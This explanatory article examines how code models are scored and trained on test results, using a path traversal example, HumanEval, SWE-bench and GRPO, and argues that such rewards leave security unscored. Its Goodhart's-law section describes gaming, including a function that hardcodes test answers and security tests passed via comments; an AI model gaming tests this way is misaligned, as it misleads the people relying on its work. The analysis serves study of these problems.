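# Test-Passing Rewards and Benchmarks in Code Model Training, and Why Code Security Lags Behind

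## How does code that works differ from code that is secure?

Code-writing AI models are language models that turn plain-language requests into computer programs. Some return a single function. Others, called coding agents, read, edit and run the files of a whole project over many steps. Developers judge these models mainly by running their programs against tests, and a model's published score is the share of its programs that pass. Increasingly, developers also use such tests in training, rewarding the model for code that passes. The tests check intended behaviour, such as whether the program sorts the list or adds the right tax. Critics argue that relying on these tests teaches models to write code that runs, but leaves the security of that code to chance.

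Code is functionally correct when it does what the request asked, which in practice means that it passes its tests. Code is secure when nobody can use it to cause something its owner did not intend. A program can have either property without the other. For example, a photo-sharing site may display every album correctly but also show private albums to a stranger who edits the web address. A program that refuses every request leaks no data, but it is not functionally correct.

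### How a code model is made

A code model usually goes through three kinds of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) credits this stage with most of a model's knowledge. For code models, much of the text is public source code, and the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a further round of pretraining that drew on GitHub code in 370 programming languages. Such code contains both secure and insecure habits, as Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*. Next comes fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of requests with good answers. In the third kind, reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces outputs, a program scores each one, and an update makes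 high-scoring outputs more likely. For code, the score can come from running tests, and a test-passing reward depends only on the results of those tests. The Qwen Team calls unit tests, which check individual pieces of code, "a reliable and scalable learning signal". The team also included some tasks that covered security, so not all developers rely on test-passing rewards alone.

### Functional tests, vulnerabilities and the CWE

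A functional test runs the code on a chosen ordinary input and compares the result with the correct answer. For example, a test of a sorting function might give it 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. When code fails a functional test, somebody notices. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner did not intend, such as reveal data, alter it or stop working. Siddiq and colleagues observe that vulnerabilities may stay hidden until someone exploits them.

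Most security researchers use the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) to name the types of mistake that produce such flaws. CWE is a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE runs with a community of contributors. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that, under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is an exploitable instance of a weakness in a particular product, and is listed in a separate register called CVE. According to MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, CWE grew out of a precursor that grouped more than 1,500 recorded vulnerabilities into roughly 290 types, and its first public draft appeared in March 2006. MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* contains 956 weaknesses, each with an arbitrary number. CWE-798, for example, is the mistake of writing a password directly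 into the source code.

The example below concerns CWE-22, path traversal, which ranks sixth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). It arises when a program builds a file path from outside input and fails to keep that path inside the intended folder.

### A function that returns a file by name

Suppose a company keeps its reports in one folder and wants a function that returns the text of any report, given its name. A few lines of Python do the job:

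```python
import os

def read_from_folder(folder, name):
    path = os.path.join(folder, name)
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
```

The call to `os.path.join` glues the folder and the name together, so that `/srv/reports` and `march.txt` become `/srv/reports/march.txt`. Let the folder hold a short report, an empty one, and a subfolder for 2025 with one more report in it. Three functional tests then cover the ordinary uses:

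```python
assert read_from_folder("/srv/reports", "march.txt") == "Sales rose"
assert read_from_folder("/srv/reports", "empty.txt") == ""
assert read_from_folder("/srv/reports", "2025/april.txt") == "Sales fell"
```

The function passes all three. Now suppose that a visitor to the company's website types the name, and enters `../../etc/passwd`. In a file path, `..` means "the folder above", so the operating system starts in `/srv/reports`, goes up two levels to the top of the disk, and then goes down to `/etc/passwd`, the file in which Unix systems list their user accounts. The function returns that file's contents. It has not malfunctioned, because it joined two strings and opened the file at the resulting location, as it does for `march.txt`.

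A repaired version works out where the path really leads before opening anything:

```python
def read_from_folder(folder, name):
    root = os.path.realpath(folder)
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(root, name))
    if os.path.commonpath([root, path]) != root:
        raise ValueError("file is outside the folder")
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
```

Here `realpath` finds a path's true location by resolving every `..` and following symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to a file or folder elsewhere. The next line rejects any location outside the permitted folder. The repaired version passes the same three functional tests as the original, so no score computed from those tests can distinguish the two.

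Models write both secure and insecure code. In *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), some model-written snippets with a path traversal weakness (CWE-22) didn't check the input, and others checked only that the file name had the expected extension. A check for `.txt` would accept `../../home/anna/diary.txt`. *SecPI* (2026) reproduces a model's step-by-step reasoning on almost the same task, in which the model works out where `../../etc/passwd` would lead, identifies CWE-22 and decides to use `realpath`.

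Insecure programs can pass functional tests in many other cases too. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) built *CWEVAL*, a set of 119 coding tasks covering 31 CWE types in five programming languages. For each task, they wrote one secure solution and at least one insecure one, and confirmed that both kinds pass all the functional tests. Because they chose tasks in which security matters, the set shows that the problem can occur across many types of weakness, but not how often it occurs in everyday programming.

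### Two ways to look for the flaw

Telling the two versions apart takes a security test, which runs the code on an attack input and fails it if the attack works:

```python
def test_no_escape():
    try:
        text = read_from_folder("/srv/reports", "../../etc/passwd")
    except (ValueError, OSError):
        return
    assert "root:" not in text
```

The test counts any error as a successful defence. If the function returns text, the test searches it for `root:`, the start of the administrator's entry in the accounts file. The original function fails and the repaired one passes. Peng and colleagues call tests of this kind outcome-driven, because they check what the code does when it runs rather than how it is written. Some of their tests check more than the returned value, such as how long a program takes (an attacker may try to freeze it) or whether it reads memory it shouldn't.

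Security tests need functional tests beside them, because code can pass a security test by doing too little. For example, the simplest defence against path traversal is to reject any name that contains a slash. This stops the attack but fails the third functional test, because `2025/april.txt` is a legitimate request. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) shows a model making a similar mistake. The task was to store values in a web response header, where an attacker can add header lines by including a line break in a value. When given notes on relevant weaknesses, the model checked the values so strictly that a user could name only one preferred language, and ordinary lists of languages failed in four samples out of five.

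Static analysis instead uses a scanner that reads source code without running it and flags known insecure patterns, such as a visitor's file name that reaches `open` unchecked. It doesn't require a specific attack to test, and MITRE's *CWE-22* entry rates its effectiveness against path traversal as high, although the scanner may need tuning. However, scanners can both miss insecure code and flag secure code. Peng and colleagues examined a rule from CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, that looks for careless checks on web addresses. The rule caught two insecure versions of a function, missed two that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure version as vulnerable. They also found that of 1,916 samples listed as vulnerable in an earlier benchmark, CyberSecEval, the benchmark's own analyser still flagged only 562, because many samples were fragments with syntax errors or missing parts. These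 findings conflict with MITRE's rating less than they seem to, because MITRE has complete products in mind, while evaluations of AI models often give the scanner a loose snippet. Still, a figure for "insecure code" depends a good deal on the tool used to measure it.

### Why passing tests cannot establish security

A single security test covers only one attack. The MITRE entry lists several repairs that look sensible but fail. One deletes only the first `../` from the name. Deleting every occurrence also fails, because `.../...//` becomes `../` after the deletions. Another repair checks that the path begins with the permitted folder, but does so before resolving any `..` in the path. Python's `os.path.join` is also unsafe on its own, because it silently discards the folder if the name is a complete path, such as `/etc/passwd`. This mistake has occurred in a published Python package.

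The table sets these versions of the function against four attacks on a Unix system. "Leak" means that the attacker gets the accounts file.

| Version of the function | Three functional tests | `../../etc/passwd` | `../../../etc/passwd` | `.../...//.../...//etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | pass | leak | leak | safe | leak |
| Delete the first `../` | pass | safe | leak | safe | leak |
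| Delete every `../` | pass | safe | safe | leak | leak |
| Check how the joined path begins | pass | leak | leak | safe | safe |
| Resolve the path, then compare | pass | safe | safe | safe | safe |

Every version passes the functional tests, and two of the broken repairs also pass the security test above, which tries only `../../etc/passwd`. The attack with the odd string fails against the version that has no check but succeeds against one that has a check. Attacks therefore have to be matched to the defence, and a fixed list of them will miss the flaws in some defences.

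Functional tests check that a program returns the expected output for each of a chosen set of inputs. A security requirement covers every input an attacker could supply, and none of them may produce a forbidden result. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) traces the difficulty of building secure systems to the negative requirement that a system prevent all unauthorized actions. One successful attack is enough to show that a program doesn't meet this requirement, but failed attacks can't prove that it does, because an untried input might still succeed.

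Full functional correctness, like security, is a claim about every input. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in 1972 that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception. If a function has a finite set of possible inputs, one can test them all. The set of possible file paths is also finite, but Linux allows paths of up to 4,095 bytes, so there are more than 10^9,800 of them, too many to test.

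In practice, functionality and security differ in who chooses the inputs. Employees who want reports type names much like the ones in the tests, so a few well-chosen tests are good evidence of how the function will work for them, and an error on one bizarre name in a billion hardly matters. An attacker looks for that name, so tests based on ordinary inputs sample the wrong population for judging security.

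Unlike tests, an argument about the code can cover every possible name, because in the repaired function every path that reaches `open` has first passed through `realpath` and the comparison. But the argument assumes that the files don't change between the check and the opening. An attacker who can write to the folder may be able to swap a harmless file for a link to `/etc/passwd` in that time. MITRE's own corrected Python script has a narrower gap. It tidies the path with `normpath`, which works only on the text and does not follow links, so an attacker could still use a link already in the folder that leads out of it. Researchers who measure security therefore use a weaker definition. Siddiq and colleagues label a program secure if it passes all the functional tests and no exploit test succeeds against it, which they describe as no known attack succeeding. Any score for "secure code" that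 is based on security tests is subject to the same qualification.

In the reports folder example, the safe function differs from the unsafe one only by a few lines that resolve the path and compare it. All three functional tests still pass without those lines. If training and the published score count only those tests, neither rewards a model for adding the check.

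## What do HumanEval, SWE-bench and test-passing rewards measure?

HumanEval measures how well a model writes single functions, and SWE-bench measures how well it changes whole projects. Both do this by running the model's code against tests and recording whether it passes. A test-passing reward applies the same kind of check during training.

### HumanEval and pass@k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval together with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code from GitHub. HumanEval contains 164 Python problems. The model sees the first line of a function and a short description, often with an example or two, and writes the rest. Each problem has an average of 7.7 tests to check the result. The researchers wrote every problem by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, where solutions to existing programming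 puzzles are easy to find. They ran the model's programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps untrusted code from damaging the computer.

Earlier evaluations often compared a program's text with that of a reference solution, but two correct programs can look very different. Chen and colleagues found that the comparison worked poorly because correct and incorrect programs got overlapping similarity scores. They argued for running tests instead, partly because human developers judge code that way.

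A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Chen and colleagues therefore reported pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. To estimate it for one problem, they generated n programs, counted the number c that passed, and computed:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs, drawn without replacement from the n, all fail. The benchmark's score is the average over all problems.

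For example, Chen and colleagues show eight programs that Codex wrote for a function that decides whether a number is prime. Three are correct, and most of the others wrongly count 1 as a prime. So pass@1 is 1 − 5/8, or 0.375, and pass@2 is 1 − 10/28, or about 0.64. When k is 6 or more, the estimate is 1, because any six of the eight programs include a correct one. On a second problem, splitting a sentence into words, only one of the eight programs is correct, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/28, or 0.25. On a benchmark of just these two problems, Codex's pass@2 would be their average, about 0.45.

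The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which uses the observed success rate c/n, gives results that are too low on average. For example, if a model solves a problem half the time, its true pass@2 is 0.75. If a researcher draws only two programs, both fail a quarter of the time, exactly one passes half the time, and both pass a quarter of the time. The simpler formula gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, for a weighted average of 0.625. The formula that Chen and colleagues used gives 0, 1 and 1, for a weighted average of 0.75. They drew 200 programs per problem, for values of k up to 100.

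The score depends heavily on k. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one program each and 70.2% with 100. Chen and colleagues give three sample problems on which Codex's chances of success on a single try are 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average pass@1 for these problems is 0.36, but the average pass@100 is 0.80, because even the third problem has a 39% chance of being solved at least once in 100 tries. A high pass@100 therefore describes what someone with good tests could get by generating many programs and keeping one that passes. Users often have no such tests. When a version of Codex with extra training on single functions generated 100 programs per problem, picking one that passed the tests solved 77.5% of the problems, while picking the one to which the model gave the highest average probability solved 44.5%.

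HumanEval is now old, but DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, still used it in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) to compare models that had only been pretrained. The strongest had a pass@1 of 76.8%.

HumanEval scores are little evidence that a model writes secure or insecure code. Chen and colleagues describe the problems as covering language comprehension, algorithms and simple mathematics, and a function that adds one to every number in a list gives an attacker nothing to exploit. They examined security in a separate experiment that did not affect the HumanEval score. They asked Codex models for code that sets up two standard kinds of encryption, RSA and AES, and counted the result as clearly insecure if it used an RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits or ran AES in ECB mode, which experts advise against. Models of all sizes often produced insecure settings, with no robust trend across a roughly tenfold range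 of sizes.

### SWE-bench

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, moved from single functions to repositories, the complete collections of files that make up software projects. They built their tasks from GitHub, where users open issues to report bugs or request features, and programmers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294.

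In each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the whole project as it stood before the fix, on average 195 words and 438,000 lines of code. It has to produce a patch, which is a list of edits to the files. It doesn't see the tests that will judge the patch, which fall into two groups:

- Fail-to-pass tests failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. Sixty per cent of tasks have only one.
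- Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The median task has about 51.

A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks the model resolves. The best model in the original experiments, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96%.

This score can count an insecure patch as a success, as the reports folder from the previous section shows. Suppose the company's function at first rejects any name that contains a slash, and an employee opens an issue because `2025/april.txt` won't open. A developer replaces the rejection with the `realpath` check and adds a test that opens the April report. That test is fail-to-pass, and the existing tests for `march.txt` and `empty.txt` are pass-to-pass. A model given the same issue only deletes the line that rejects slashes. The April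 report now opens and the other two still do, so the task counts as resolved. But a visitor can now type `../../etc/passwd` and read the accounts file, which was impossible before the patch.

The model's patch would fail if the project already had the security test `test_no_escape` in a file that the developer's pull request edited. The test would have passed before the developer's fix, because the function rejected slashes, and also after it, which makes it a pass-to-pass test. SWE-bench takes its tests only from the files that the pull request edited, so the scoring software wouldn't run `test_no_escape` if it were in another file.

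SWE-bench contains some checks that bear on security, though nobody selected them for that purpose. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the code that validated usernames accepted a name with a line break at the end. The developer's fix makes the validator reject such names, so a test that failed before the fix presumably submits one. Attackers try this kind of input, such as the line breaks in web headers in Al Mamun and Uddin's example. Another Django task concerns the function that checks a visitor's username and password. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces both tasks, though to make a different point. Django supplies 850 of the 2,294 tasks, according to the software developer Simon Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026), so code that handles logins and visitors' input is probably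 not rare in the benchmark. Whether a patch is tested for security still depends on what the project's developers thought to check, and in which file they put the check. Researchers who looked for vulnerabilities in patches that models wrote for SWE-bench therefore had to add their own checks.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

Many published scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that OpenAI released in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers on each, and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. The best published score reached 80.9% by early 2026. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

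The first of OpenAI's two reasons was that many tests rejected correct solutions. Its reviewers examined 138 tasks that o3, an OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks (16% of the full set). The most common flaw was that the tests required details the issue never mentioned. For example, the tests for one task import a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function any other name fails. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude tests that call functions first created in the developer's fix, but evidently missed some. In other tasks, the tests covered more than the description did. One task from a mathematics library describes a single bug, but its tests check the fixes for three.

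The second reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions during training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. All three could reproduce the developer's fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Given only the number of the username task, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected validation rule and the line numbers of the change. Contamination raises the score, whereas flawed tests lower it.

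OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026. By then, leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The research group Epoch AI still runs 484 of the Verified tasks, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

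Security was not among OpenAI's reasons in either case. The closest reason was that some SWE-Bench Pro tasks have tests that check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the label human reviewers chose most often, while OpenAI's automated review gave it to 4.1%. Even tests that covered every requested feature would not check resistance to attacks unless someone had requested protection against them.

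### How test results become a reward

Tests can also train a model. An early example was CodeRL, which researchers at Salesforce published in 2022. They trained a second network to predict whether a program would fail to compile, crash, fail a test or pass, and used its predictions to guide updates to the model that wrote the code. Many developers now use a simpler method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used for the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a programming problem, one round of GRPO works as follows:

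1. The model writes a group of programs for the same problem. DeepSeek used 16.
2. Software runs each program against the tests.
3. Each program gets a reward, in the simplest case 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.
4. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. The result is called the advantage.
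5. An update makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative advantage less likely.

Two further terms keep the model from changing too fast. One limits how much a single update can gain from changing the probability of any one output, and the other penalizes the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with RL alone for 10,400 steps, each using 512 outputs for 32 problems.

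Suppose the model writes four versions of `read_from_folder`, and we run each against the three functional tests from the previous section. Two versions pass, so the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Program | Functional tests passed | Reward | Advantage | Attack with `../../etc/passwd` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the path, no check | 3 of 3 | 1 | +1 | leak |
| Resolves the path, then compares | 3 of 3 | 1 | +1 | safe |
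| Rejects any name with a slash | 2 of 3 | 0 | −1 | safe |
| No check, and crashes on empty files | 2 of 3 | 0 | −1 | leak |

The calculation doesn't use the last column. The update gives the insecure program in the first row the same weight as the secure one in the second, and pushes the model away from the third program even though it would have stopped the attack. Judged on function alone, that is the right outcome, because the third program rejects a legitimate request. Any two programs that pass the same tests get the same reward, regardless of how they handle other inputs or how clear or careless the code is. Slowness or heavy memory use affects the reward only if it makes a test fail.

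The size of the advantage depends on how many programs in the group pass. If one of 16 passes, its advantage is about +3.9 and the others get about −0.26 each. If 15 pass, they get about +0.26 each and the one failure gets about −3.9. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO therefore gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. If all 16 programs pass or all 16 fail, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the comparison, even if half of the programs are insecure. GRPO also gives every token of a program the same advantage. When the program in the second row gets its +1, the lines with `realpath` receive as much credit as the line that opens the file, although only the line that opens the file affected the test results.

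Coding agents are trained in the same way, but with longer attempts. In the system described in *Sandman* (2026), each task supplies an issue, a repository and tests, and the agent runs commands and edits files in a sandbox over many turns. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts its changes as a patch and applies them to a fresh copy of the project in a second sandbox. The tests run there, and their results become the reward for GRPO. *Sandman* reports measurements from 122 training runs on SWE-bench Verified, so those runs trained on tasks from a well-known benchmark.

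The reward for agents is often all or nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter agent with a reward of 1 if the whole test suite passed at the end of the attempt and 0 otherwise, so a patch that passed nine tests out of ten got 0. *SWE-Universe* (2026), from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, used the same kind of pass/fail reward. It first removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for the model, which makes sense because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical rewards. Training then raised one model's score on a multilingual version of SWE-bench from about 32% to a peak of 42%. This is good evidence that test-passing rewards teach models to pass tests, and it helps explain why developers like these rewards.

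Running real tests for thousands of attempts takes a lot of computing resources, so *SWE-World* (2026) uses a language model as a "virtual test runner". The model reads the patch and the tests, writes a predicted test report, and then assigns a reward of 1 or 0. The tests are still fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, so even a perfect simulation would miss whatever the real tests miss.

SWE-RL, which researchers at Meta and several universities published in 2025, rewarded a model for how closely the text of its patch matched the developer's, without using any tests. In principle, this reward can reflect omissions that tests miss. If the developer's patch includes a `realpath` check, leaving it out makes the model's patch less similar, even if no test covers the check. However, the reward would also favour copying the developer's mistakes. Good patches that take a different approach would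 score badly, which is the problem Chen and colleagues had found with comparing text.

### What developers disclose about their coding rewards

For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek checked answers to programming-contest problems against "a suite of predefined test cases" and gave equal weight to a second reward component for formatting. The DeepSeek-R1 paper also includes a prompt for a model to write generators of "large, diverse and adversarial inputs" for such problems. Here "adversarial" means large enough to make inefficient or incorrect programs exceed a time limit, and does not refer to attackers.

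DeepSeek-R1's training also included a safety reward to discourage harmful content. DeepSeek trained a reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe" and used it on general queries. Programming problems kept their rule-based reward. A mention of "safety" in a technical report therefore doesn't mean that anyone scored the generated code for vulnerabilities.

*DeepSeek-V4* is less specific about RL. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with GRPO, then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them. It considers simple rules or test cases sufficient when results are easy to verify, and otherwise has a model grade the output against written criteria. DeepSeek doesn't say what the tests for its coding specialist check, and it names no reward for code security. The closest it comes is a prompt instruction, separate from the reward, that tells the model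 in its highest-effort mode to test its reasoning against "adversarial scenarios".

The Qwen Team has been more explicit, reporting that some of the RL tasks for Qwen3-Coder-Next covered security. *SWE-Universe*, also by Qwen's developers, describes only the pass/fail result of each task's test script. Whether security enters the reward can therefore differ between training methods, even for a single developer.

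## Why would training on test results leave security behind?

Under a test-passing reward, the version of `read_from_folder` that leaks the accounts file receives the same reward as the version that protects it. Critics conclude that such training improves code's functionality while its security lags behind. Whether that follows depends on how a model changes when secure and insecure habits receive the same reward.

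### Who makes the argument

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six coding agents tasks whose descriptions never mentioned security, and found that most of the code worked but was insecure. They concluded that agents secure code "as a side effect of writing it well", without anticipating how people will use and attack it. They suggest that this "could be a consequence" of the field's focus on training agents to pass tests, and recommend training that also scores how well the code deals with likely attacks.

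Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, in *Smarter, but Not Safer*, compared successive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Security lagged behind function, so they describe security as a separate objective that needs explicit training. They also note that OpenAI presented the coding ability of GPT-5.2 mainly through functional benchmarks. They did not test whether training rewards caused the lag.

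A technology chief at Veracode, a software security company, makes a similar complaint in TechRadar's *Why LLMs are plateauing*, writing that developers have put significant effort into correctness and paid less attention to security. But the article attributes the lack of progress to training data, in which secure and insecure public code look like equally legitimate answers.

These critics could be making either a weaker or a stronger claim. The weaker claim is that test-passing rewards do nothing to favour secure code, which follows almost directly from how the reward works. The stronger claim is that these rewards make working code less secure, which requires the further assumption that secure code is less likely to earn the reward.

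### Goodhart's law, gaming and neglect

Test results are a proxy for good software, meaning a measurable quantity that developers optimize in place of the goal they care about. According to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. A measure is useful while it rises and falls with the goal, but optimization favours any change that raises the measure, including changes that do nothing for the goal or harm it.

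*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts faulty proxy rewards into three types. Some give the right qualities the wrong relative importance, some use the wrong concept to represent a quality, and some measure the right thing over too narrow a domain. Functional tests fit the third type well, because they check a program's behaviour only on ordinary inputs.

A model can score well on a proxy without meeting the goal in two ways. One is gaming, in which the code passes the tests but doesn't really work:

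```python
def read_from_folder(folder, name):
    answers = {"march.txt": "Sales rose",
               "empty.txt": "",
               "2025/april.txt": "Sales fell"}
    return answers[name]
```

This function passes all three functional tests without opening a file, so it is useless, although it also leaks nothing to a path traversal attack. The other way is neglect, as in the original `read_from_folder`, where the code works but some quality that nobody scored is left to chance.

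Neglect and gaming are both concerns in schools. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the skills on the test. They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gamed the test in 1989 by passing the answers to students.

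The two problems need different remedies. Hidden tests, or more of them, would expose the function with the stored answers. They would do little about neglect, because the leaking function would pass even a perfect set of functional tests. Security tests address neglect, but models can game them too. Wu and colleagues' security experts found that a solution could sometimes pass older security tests by including specific comments, because those tests checked the code's text, not its behaviour. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) likewise reports that measured security progress can diverge from results on tests held back from training.

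### Paying for one task out of several

Economists have studied what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the effort has a personal cost. The employer sees an imperfect measure of some tasks and none of others, and chooses how strongly to tie pay to what it can measure. In their teaching example, the employer can measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking. If the measurement is perfect, the best bonus for basic skills is:

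```
best bonus = B1 − B2 × d
```

B1 and B2 are the values to the employer of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. The letter d stands for how much effort on higher-order thinking the teacher gives up for each extra unit spent on basic skills. (The original formula expresses d through the teacher's cost function.) Let B1 be 10 and B2 be 8:

- If the tasks compete and d is 0.5, the best bonus is 6.
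- If the tasks are independent, d is 0 and the best bonus is 10.
- If the tasks help each other and d is −0.5, the best bonus is 14.

When d reaches 1.25, the best bonus falls to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this kind of reasoning to explain why many contracts pay a fixed wage even when some of the work is easy to measure. For example, a bonus for finishing a house renovation on time could take the builder's attention away from careful work the owner can't easily check.

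Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a harsher result for machines. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but limited resources prevent all of them from growing at once, and a robot optimizes a proxy that covers only some of them. If the optimization converges, it drives every attribute missing from the proxy to its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could score higher by giving up a little of a missing attribute and spending the freed resources on one in the proxy.

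Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four must add up to no more than 100. The best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, its best score comes from setting each of these to about 7.1 and the other two to zero, which lowers the total to about 14. In their simulation, the person's overall benefit rises at first and declines later, so early improvement doesn't guarantee that a proxy is harmless.

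They also show when a partial proxy does no harm. If the robot can hold the missing attributes constant, every gain on the proxy is a real gain. If it can't, a person can still make progress by repeatedly updating the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most, as long as the robot moves slowly enough and wastes nothing.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning to AI agents. Assuming that an agent has a limited budget of effort and is evaluated on only some qualities of its work, they prove that it will never put more effort into an unscored quality than its designer would choose, and will usually put in less. They call this "reward hacking", a term other researchers often use for gaming, but their theorem mostly describes neglect. They compare the agent with an ideal agent that has the same budget,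 not with the same agent before training. If training also increases the budget, effort on security can rise while remaining below the ideal.

Part of this theory carries over to code. Test-passing rewards score some qualities and omit others, and training does change a model's behaviour in response. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that teachers would teach some higher-order thinking without any bonus for it, much as a model brings some secure habits from pretraining. Other assumptions carry over less well:

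- **Competition for resources.** A model has limits on the length of its answers and the number of steps it can take, so security and function may compete. But the repaired `read_from_folder` is only three lines longer than the original and passes the same tests, so in this case security takes nothing away from function.
- **A proxy that can always rise.** In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof, more of a scored attribute always earns a higher score. A pass/fail reward stops at 1, and GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every program passes.
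- **Unrestrained optimization.** Their robot eventually gets as high a score as the world allows. Trainers of code models often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and they stop training after a limited number of steps.
- **A personal cost of work.** A teacher gets tired and may dislike risk, and both affect the best contract. Nothing in a code model's training corresponds closely to either.

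### The neutral case

The drift penalty makes it possible to calculate what training should do when security and function don't compete. Suppose that a trainer wants to maximize:

```
average reward − β × drift
```

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the programs that the new model writes. A larger β holds the model closer to its starting point. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one program to another can't improve the total. This requires the quantity

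```
reward − β × log(new probability / old probability)
```

to be the same for every program. Solving for the new probability gives:

```
new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z
```

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) proves that this optimum is unique.

With a test-passing reward, every program that passes gets the same factor, exp(1/β), and every program that fails gets exp(0), which is 1. If a secure program was twice as likely as an insecure one before training, and both pass, it is still twice as likely afterwards. Training therefore changes how often the model writes working code, but not what share of that code is insecure.

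Suppose half of a model's programs for some task work, and 40% of the working ones are insecure. Training then raises the share that work to 95%. The odds of working rise from 1:1 to 19:1, so exp(1/β) is 19 and β is about 0.34.

| Type of program | Before training | Factor | Weight | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, secure | 30% | 19 | 570 | 57% |
| Works, insecure | 20% | 19 | 380 | 38% |
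| Doesn't work | 50% | 1 | 50 | 5% |

Before training, 20 of the 50 working programs are insecure, and afterwards 38 of the 95 are, which is 40% in both cases. But working, insecure code has nearly doubled as a share of everything the model writes, from 20% to 38%. Users tend to notice and reject code that doesn't work, so more insecure code now gets past them. Working, secure code has also nearly doubled, from 30% to 57%, so a developer who reports far more secure, working programs and a critic who reports far more vulnerable ones could both be accurate.

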